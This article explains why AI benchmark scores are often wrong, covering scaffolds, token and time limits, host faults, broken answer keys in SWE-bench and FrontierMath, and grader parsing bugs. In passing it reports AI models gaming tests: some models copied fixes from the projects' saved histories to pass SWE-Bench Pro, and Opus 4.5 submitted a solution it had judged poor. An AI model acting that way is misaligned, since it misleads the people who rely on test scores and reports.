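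Kapoor argues that companies should say which scaffold they used whenever they publish a score, which most don't do. The HAL team began to look for scaffolds that suit particular models, which somewhat weakens the comparability HAL was built to provide.

### METR's comparison

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported a test in which the companies' scaffolds had no such advantage. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Readers had suspected that its results were too low because it used two simple scaffolds of its own instead of Claude Code and Codex.

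One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, lets the model act, look at the result and act again. The other, Triframe, has several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them, then carries out only the highest-rated one. METR compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about as often as not. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant.

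METR looked for faults that might have held back the companies' scaffolds. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also raised the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary result barely changed. Less extensive tests with several earlier models had not shown major improvements either.

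METR points out that people usually work alongside Claude Code and Codex, whereas its tests leave the agent on its own. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### Why the two results differ

The two teams most likely got different results because they compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. METR's ReAct scaffold is a plain loop that leaves most decisions to the model. CORE-Agent had detailed instructions and, at least in the 2026 runs, technical faults. Claude Code could be about as good as a plain loop and still be far better than a scaffold that suits the model badly. In that case, HAL's 42% reflects CORE-Agent's weaknesses more than any special strength of Claude Code. METR's result also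 makes it less likely that tuning explains the gap, because a model trained to work in Claude Code should have had some advantage on METR's tasks too.

The tasks may matter as well. CORE-Bench mostly involves getting somebody else's code to run, which is everyday work for a programming tool. METR thinks its own tasks differ somewhat from what people do with these tools. Running Opus 4.5 in ReAct on CORE-Bench would help separate the two explanations, since a score close to 78% would mean that CORE-Agent was the problem.

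METR's finding of no detectable difference also covers only two models and doesn't rule out a moderate difference. METR thinks small changes to the prompts in Claude Code and Codex could improve their results. Companies also update these tools often. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench v1.1 was about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one, in which the model ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much.

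## Budgets, time limits and infrastructure faults

Most of the Claude models' failures in Claude Code on the revised CORE-Bench were timeouts, which benchmarks score the same as wrong answers. The best-known dispute over such failures began when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. Critics pointed out that some puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write and that others had no solution. But the models also failed on puzzles with short solutions.

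### How an unfinished attempt becomes a failure

Most services cap the number of tokens a model can write in one reply, and private reasoning usually counts towards the cap. A model that reaches the cap stops mid-sentence, and the grader finds no answer. Agents can also run out of time or steps, as models often did on InterCode-CTF after finding the flag. If an agent's program needs more memory than the tester allows, the computer shuts the program down. Sometimes the request to the company hosting the model fails, and the model never receives the task.

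Malformed tool calls are partly model errors, but their effect also depends on the scaffold. An agent must request each action in a fixed format, and if it omits a bracket, a strict scaffold may ignore the request while a tolerant one carries it out. In Palisade's hacking tests, changing how the scaffold parsed the model's commands affected the results more than any other single change.

Testers also differ in how they treat unfinished attempts. ARC Prize's leaderboard has marked missing outputs as incorrect. According to Epoch AI, infrastructure trouble led OpenAI to leave out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70% of the other 477, counting the missing 23 as failures would lower its score to 66.8%.

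Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that pass-or-fail scores hide such problems, and that testers therefore have to read the run logs.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the output cap

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step, with 25 attempts at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens per attempt. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, then dropped to almost zero. Near that point, the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

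The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the other n − 1 disks to the middle peg, and afterwards move them back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

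M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2^n − 1.

The models had to list every move in a format like "[1, 0, 2]", which means "move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, the finished list alone has these lengths:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Share of the 64,000-token cap |
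|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

A complete answer for 13 disks therefore doesn't fit. The real limit may have been lower, because the prompt told models to include the complete list whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A model that wrote the list once while reasoning and once in its answer would need about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks, so it could solve at most 11 disks.

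### What the critics found

The first version of Apple's paper included towers of more than 12 disks and scored the models as failing on them. Lawsen argues that models can identify the pattern but decline to write it all out. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

The river-crossing puzzle had a worse fault, which was that its larger versions were impossible. In the puzzle, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat with k seats is enough only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for all groups of more than three pairs. Three seats are enough for at most five pairs, so a model that correctly said a puzzle with six or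 more was impossible would have scored zero.

Lawsen also noticed that the prompt for a block-stacking puzzle required the shortest solution, although the grader accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest can be much harder, so models may have used tokens on a requirement that didn't affect the score.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got it right, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise success rates.

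### Failures well below the cap

Lawsen's first calculation greatly overstated the importance of the output cap because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. That would have used up the 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected comment, Lawsen puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks and acknowledges that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine.

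An eight-disk answer takes up only 4% of the cap. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 at eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 at ten disks. These early errors also count against Lawsen's revised explanation, that models chose to stop early, because if a model had done so, the moves it did list would be correct. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a separate test with a budget of only 30,000 tokens, in which no answer was cut off, and concludes that token limits were not the main problem.

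Small, random slips are another possible explanation, since one wrong move spoils the whole list, but they don't fit the detailed results. If a model got each move wrong 1% of the time, it would solve five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks practically never, so its accuracy would seem to collapse even though its error rate per move stayed the same. But Claude was nearly perfect at five disks, and it sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks even though it got past move 100 with ten. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words didn't help either, as its success rate at eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero.

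The river-crossing results remain valid for small groups. Three pairs can cross in a two-seat boat in 11 trips, and writing these down takes very few tokens. Models still mostly failed, and Claude made its first mistake as early as the fourth trip.

### Which of Apple's claims survive

Shojaee and colleagues removed the towers of more than 12 disks and the groups of six or more pairs. Neither set of failures was evidence about the models. The researchers explain the second change by saying that groups that large need a bigger boat, which alters the puzzle, but they don't say outright that the original puzzles were impossible.

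The central observation still holds. Without tools, these models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long series of simple steps, and they failed well before they reached their output limit. It also holds that the models reasoned less near the point of collapse, but the cause is unclear. This could reflect a limit on what the models can do, or they could have learned to avoid very long answers.

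Shojaee and colleagues also found that models did no better when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle. This isn't surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, because Lawsen's test suggests that the models could already produce the procedure and that their difficulty was in carrying it out. The result was the same for a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers, but the procedure supplied there was a trial-and-error search. Following it by hand can take many more steps than the solution, so it may not have helped much.

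The suggestion of fundamental barriers to general reasoning goes well beyond this evidence, which comes from a few models working without tools on four puzzles. Lawsen's claim that the models' reasoning was intact is also too strong. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example that models have probably seen many times. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand even though software could do it. Writing the program and executing it by hand are different tasks, so success at writing it doesn't prove that Apple's scores for executing it were too low.

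### Memory and time on coding benchmarks

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much such limits lower scores by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system had shut down any task that exceeded that amount, even briefly. The official leaderboard ran on a more lenient system, and Anthropic's scores didn't match those on the leaderboard.

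| Resources allowed | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. When the limits were raised further, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The higher limits also let the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, and under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and don't run out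 of memory.

A shutdown caused by a momentary spike in memory use is clearly an infrastructure fault. But an agent that runs out of memory because it chose a wasteful method has failed under a real constraint, and a tester might reasonably want to know that.

The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. These gains are small compared with those from changing the scaffold on CORE-Bench, where Opus 4.5 solved 16 more of the 45 tasks. They still matter on leaderboards, where the top models are often a few points apart. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers documented their setup and used the same one for each model.

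Terminal-Bench (2026) later found that eight of its 89 tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach. Version 2.1 fixed these and 20 others, and Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code rose by 12.1%. Nobody has reported how much of that rise came from the extra resources. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method of first running tasks with far more resources than they need. It now allows eight hours per task, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit its output cap, and a setting that allows longer replies was off, so its score may be somewhat too low.

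### Faults at the companies that host models

Testers usually reach a model over the internet, through an interface called an API. Several companies may host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that the choice of host affected the score of every open model it tested on GPQA-Diamond. Some hosts refused requests, returned empty replies, or cut replies off before the model had reached its length limit. Epoch counted the refused requests as wrong answers in this comparison. Other hosts enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed equally well at "low", "medium" and "high".

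Such faults affected new models more than established ones. This is a problem because testers want to publish soon after a release, when the hosts have had the least time to fix their software.

The type of API can matter even when every request succeeds. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API, which it later used on ARC-AGI-3 to keep the model's reasoning. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated user, differ by 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard format that most hosts support. A gap that large could make a strong model look mediocre, though both companies have an interest in getting testers to use their own interfaces.

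### How METR handles failures caused by the setup

METR's guidance for testers (2024) divides the causes of failure into three groups. "Spurious" causes are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit on the model. "Real" causes have no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn the missing skill. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that works on the current task but might cause problems on others.

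*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a new model. METR first tries the model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Because the sets are separate, the fixes are less likely to be tailored to the test tasks. METR restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, and checks afterwards that the model had enough tokens.

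When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, its staff read many of an earlier version's failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Some were ambiguous, and others assumed that the agent could do things the setup didn't allow. Excluding the seven tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

The 28% increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which ranged from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. METR acknowledges that the increase is also biased upwards, because staff looked for faults only in failed runs and so wouldn't have corrected faults that helped the model succeed. GPT-5's time horizon rose by about the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

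The developer can also cause a fault. METR learned eight days after first getting access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. The published results date from after that warning.

### Larger token budgets

The biggest measured effects come from limits that work as the testers intended. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than hacking tests usually allow. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, though older models gained less.

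At 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive one less than $60. A serious attacker could easily afford that, and spending more takes no technical skill. The AI Security Institute found gains of up to 59% on its simulated networks when the token budget increased from 10 million to 100 million.

AISI's later study *More compute, more capability* explains why a fixed token budget hides the most impressive successes. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so the longest tasks are the first to hit the limit. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. With 50 million, that length rose to about 14 hours. A fixed budget also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from a larger one. Over the past year, the trend was about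 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

AISI draws its curves by counting how many runs had succeeded by each point in the budget. This may slightly exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget, because an agent given a small one might hurry to submit something. METR reminds agents to submit when they are nearly out of tokens, and for some models this produced a small jump in the score at the end.

More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score in AISI's study levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on its software tasks, up from an earlier limit of 2 million, but the benefit was modest after the first 5 million. Sato, answering questions about METR's tests in an online forum, wrote that METR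 originally chose the 2 million limit because it was high enough not to hold models back, but that the choice might be out of date.

### Limits that testers set on purpose

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for some of its tests, although it says that this limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps the limit because it wants to compare new models with old ones under the same conditions, and because without it the best models would succeed so often on the existing tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

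A result of 2 hours under that limit accurately measures how far a model gets on a small budget, but 14 hours is the better estimate of what an attacker could do with the same model for a few tens of dollars per attempt. A score lowered by failed requests or an impossible river-crossing puzzle does not accurately measure either.

Irregular proposes that testers who care about cost divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. For example, a $1 attempt that works 2% of the time costs $50 per success on average, while a $10 attempt that works 30% of the time costs about $33, so the larger budget is cheaper. Past some point, the cost per success rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and wants all testers to publish their limits on tokens, steps, time and money, which many still don't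 do consistently.

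## Broken tasks and wrong answer keys

A bigger token budget can't help with a task that nobody can pass, such as Apple's river-crossing puzzles for six or more pairs or any question with a wrong answer key. In 2026, reviewers found serious faults in about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and in 42% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. GPT-5.5's reported score on FrontierMath's hardest problems then rose from 35% to 73%, mostly but perhaps not entirely because the problems were repaired.

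### The highest possible score

Suppose that no model can pass a share b of a benchmark's tasks. The best possible score is then 1 − b. If a model solves a share a of the sound tasks, its overall score is s = (1 − b) × a, and so

a = s / (1 − b).

For example, if 30 of 100 questions have wrong answer keys, a model that scores 56% has solved 56 of the 70 questions with correct keys, or 80%.

The faults cost the model a × b points, so a better model loses more. With 30% of the tasks broken, the losses look like this:

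| Share of sound tasks solved | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3 |
| 50% | 35% | 15 |
| 90% | 63% | 27 |

A weak model would have failed most of the broken tasks anyway, as happened on CORE-Bench. Broken tasks also make progress look slower. If 30% of tasks can't be passed, an improvement from 50% to 90% on the rest raises the overall score by only 28 points. But the faults shrink every model's score by the same factor, so the ranking can still be right.

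The formula assumes that every broken task produces a failure and that every success is deserved. Neither was true of the programming benchmarks.

### SWE-bench and the first review

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. It uses resolved issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features, from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the developers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. That fix must pass every test in two groups, which the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix. The second checks that everything else still works.

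The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, but a different fix can be just as good. In one task, the issue is about a function in the scikit-learn library that ignores its "copy" setting. The developers had decided to retire the setting. Their test checks for a warning in the exact words they agreed on in a discussion that the model can't see, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

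For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct fix, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to turn 500 of the remaining tasks into SWE-bench Verified.

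With the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of that rise could have come from removing hard tasks rather than broken ones. To check, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they should take a developer and found that scores rose within these groups too, most clearly for the quickest fixes. This is fairly good evidence that the original benchmark underestimated GPT-4o.

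The reviewers had also discarded many tasks that a model could pass. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the tasks that were kept. If all the discarded tasks had been impossible, its original score would have meant that it solved about 50% of the kept tasks. The two scores are consistent only if it also passed roughly 8% of the discarded tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict.

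Early scaffolds also kept scores down, in addition to broken tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

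They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for one task call a new function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so they crash on a correct solution that uses another name. In 18.8% of the tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the model had no reason to do. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs at once and tested all three, but the model got a description of only one. Another 5.1% of the tasks had miscellaneous faults.

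The 59.4% is a share of only part of the benchmark and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass those 82 and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved about 97% of the sound tasks.

That is too generous, because some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The tasks come from public projects, and companies train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the detail that the software had added such a setting around version 4.1.

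OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and up to 15 turns to draw out what a model had memorized. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and fix from the task's ID alone.

This problem, called contamination, raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. Both can affect the same task, since a model that has memorized the developers' fix can supply the function name the tests require. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memorizing those fixes alone could have added up to 6 points to GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI's questioning showed that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from this, so it is unclear whether the best scores on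 SWE-bench Verified were too low or too high.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still lists results for 484 of the 500 tasks but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-Bench Pro: a score above the ceiling

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. The benchmark has longer, more realistic tasks, but its creators had also extracted them automatically from the histories of software projects. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

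OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a two-stage audit. First, an automated filter read each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored the project's code, which helped them tell vague tasks from ones a programmer could work out from the code. The agents did this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task, forming their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis.

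The agents and the engineers arrived at different totals, which OpenAI summarises as about 30%. Either total would put the ceiling below the 80.3% that the top model had actually scored, which is about 587 tasks:

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Ceiling if no model could pass them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the top model must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |
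| Broken tasks whose main fault is lenient tests | about 30 | about 69 |

Lenient tests explain some of these passes, because OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests barely check the requested feature. But even if the top model passed every lenient task, it must also have passed at least 26 (by the agents' count) or 36 (by the engineers' count) broken tasks whose main fault was something else.

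A model could have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered the fix. Some models copied the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were finding solutions in the projects' saved histories.

The formula can't correct this score, because dividing 80.3% by 0.7 gives 115%, which is impossible. OpenAI's audit is a good reason to distrust SWE-Bench Pro scores, but it doesn't show that they are too low.

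### FrontierMath: errors in 42% of the problems

FrontierMath has several hundred original math problems, and Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of them private. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level.

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grader for one problem was wrong. When Epoch regraded the saved answers, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 each gained a problem, worth about 2 points. The other problem had a mistake in the question itself, so Epoch had to run it again. It reran only the models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved the corrected version. Epoch also found a mistake in one of the public problems, which didn't ask what its author had intended. Several models had correctly answered the question as written.

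These were not isolated cases. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people check them, and released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
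| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, and earlier reviews had suggested that only about one in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar, as the formula predicts. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Because 128 of 300 problems were faulty, the highest possible score on the old Tiers 1 to 3 was about 57%, so a model of Fable 5's ability would have scored about 50%, 37 points lower. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, no model reached 2%, and the same errors lowered scores by at most 1.5 points.

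The old ceiling may already have misled people about what models could do. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported running GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1 to 3. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5, so GPT-5 seemed to be nearing its limit. All the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57%.

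That matches the ceiling implied by the later audit. The match could be a coincidence, and it doesn't prove that models had solved every sound problem. But if the faulty problems were impossible to pass, GPT-5's 46% was about 80% of the highest achievable score, and errors in the answer key caused much of the apparent limit. Tier 4 shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that models had collectively solved 20 of the 48 problems, when perhaps only 29 were sound at the time.

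### Did the repairs alone double GPT-5.5's score?

A Digital Applied article, which collected its figures from other websites, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4 before the revision and 72.5% after. It attributes the rise mostly to the corrected problems, a claim that can be checked against Epoch AI's counts.

GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems, for an old score of 35.4%. Epoch removed seven of the 48 and corrected up to 12 more. If all 12 corrected problems were private and no model could have passed them before, 29 of the original 48 were sound. In that case, GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 29 sound problems, or 59%, and the formula predicts the same score on the new version.

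The reported score, 72.5%, is almost 14 points higher. If GPT-5.5 had solved the same 17 problems again and all 12 repaired ones, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. The reported score equals 29 of 40, so one problem may have gone unscored. The repairs could explain nearly all of the increase, but only if GPT-5.5 solved every repaired problem. With a 59% chance of solving each one, it would solve all 12 about once in 600 attempts.

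Different settings could also explain the change in score. Epoch AI lists the same prompt and the same million-token limit for both versions, and it had raised the limit tenfold in November 2025, months before GPT-5.5's first score. But Digital Applied doesn't say who ran that first test, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has used a different method in its own FrontierMath tests, so the two scores may not come from the same setup.

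Luck probably played a part too. The new score has a margin of error of 7.1 points, and results on so few problems vary from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, with only four in common.

The repaired problems may also have been easier for AI than the rest. A model helping with a review can most easily spot a wrong answer when it can solve the problem itself. Errors in problems that no model can solve yet would then remain among the problems judged sound, and the 59% would be too low.

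Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, rose from 48% to 75.6%. The formula gives 79%, so the repairs could explain the whole rise, although the system's first run had no cap on computing power and the other models' runs did. For GPT-5.5, the repairs can readily account for about 23 of the 37 points, so although its old score was clearly an underestimate, it is misleading to say that fixing the errors doubled it.

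### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because o3 had trouble with them. That is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions. But the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, where o3 may have passed some tests that accept wrong solutions.

One programmer warned about such tests the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one, so they never check the new feature. The audit also found a test that fails any model that programs "is not one of" correctly, because the test came from a version of the software in which "is not one of" did the same as "is one of".

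OpenAI's later audit reported lenient tests in only 4% to 9% of the same benchmark's tasks. The audit probably missed many tasks that models pass too easily, because its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts and the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter flagged.

An invented benchmark of 100 tasks shows how much this matters. Suppose 70 tasks are sound, 20 are impossible, and ten accept any answer. A strong model solves 80% of the sound tasks and a weak one solves 20%:

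| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 66% | 24% |
| Without the impossible tasks | 82.5% | 30% |
| Without either kind of broken task | 80% | 20% |

Removing only the impossible tasks brings the strong model's score much closer to its true value, but it makes the weak model's score less accurate, raising it from 24% to 30% when the true value is 20%. Lenient tasks raise weak models' scores most, because strong models would have solved many of them properly.

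An audit of one model's failures can also favour that model over its rivals. If a test requires a particular function name and o3 happens to choose it, the auditors never review the task, and models that choose other names keep failing it. METR acknowledged a related bias in its own search for faulty tasks, which covered only failed runs.

Checking where models disagree with the answer key can also reveal errors in the key, though not all of them. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They confirmed 63 wrong keys, or 1.2% of the questions. The true number could be higher, because this method misses questions where the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

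Testers can find undeserved passes by submitting empty answers, which some tests accept, or by carefully reading a small random sample of the passes. If 10% of a model's passes are undeserved, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

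## From model output to published number: answer extraction, baselines and curve fitting

A model can answer a valid question correctly and still get no credit if the scoring program fails to find the answer in the model's text. When Hugging Face fixed this step on its leaderboard of open models in 2025, some model families' maths scores doubled or almost tripled. Errors can also enter later, when researchers subtract one score from another to measure an improvement, or when METR converts thousands of passes and failures into a single length of time.

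### Right answers that the grader couldn't read

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard included MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 high-school and university problems. The prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to end its answer as they did, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program looked for that wording, converted the model's answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the correct answer.

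Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists answers that this program misread and that its replacement, Math-Verify, reads correctly:

| End of the model's reply | Old program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| So it's 1/9 | nothing found | 1/9 |
| Concluding he has 5 cars (with the 5 in a box) | nothing found | 5 |
| The final answer is 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. I hope it is correct. | 0 | the whole equation |

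The third reply used the required wording, but the program kept only the zero. When comparing answers with the key, it also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers and rejected "k = 1" when the key had "1".

Months earlier, in July 2024, a user had asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (invalid-access, 2024) why Meta's large model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72%, and another user suspected a parsing error. Hugging Face found the faults when it looked into Alibaba's Qwen models, which scored much lower on the leaderboard than in Alibaba's own tests.

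Hugging Face then re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, or 61 problems, but the gains varied widely. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put the final answer in a box, which the old program couldn't read. On the algebra problems, a few models gained nearly 90 points.

A model's score is the share of problems it solves multiplied by the share of its right answers that the program recognises. For a score that almost tripled, the program must have recognised only a little over a third of the right answers, assuming that Math-Verify makes no mistakes.

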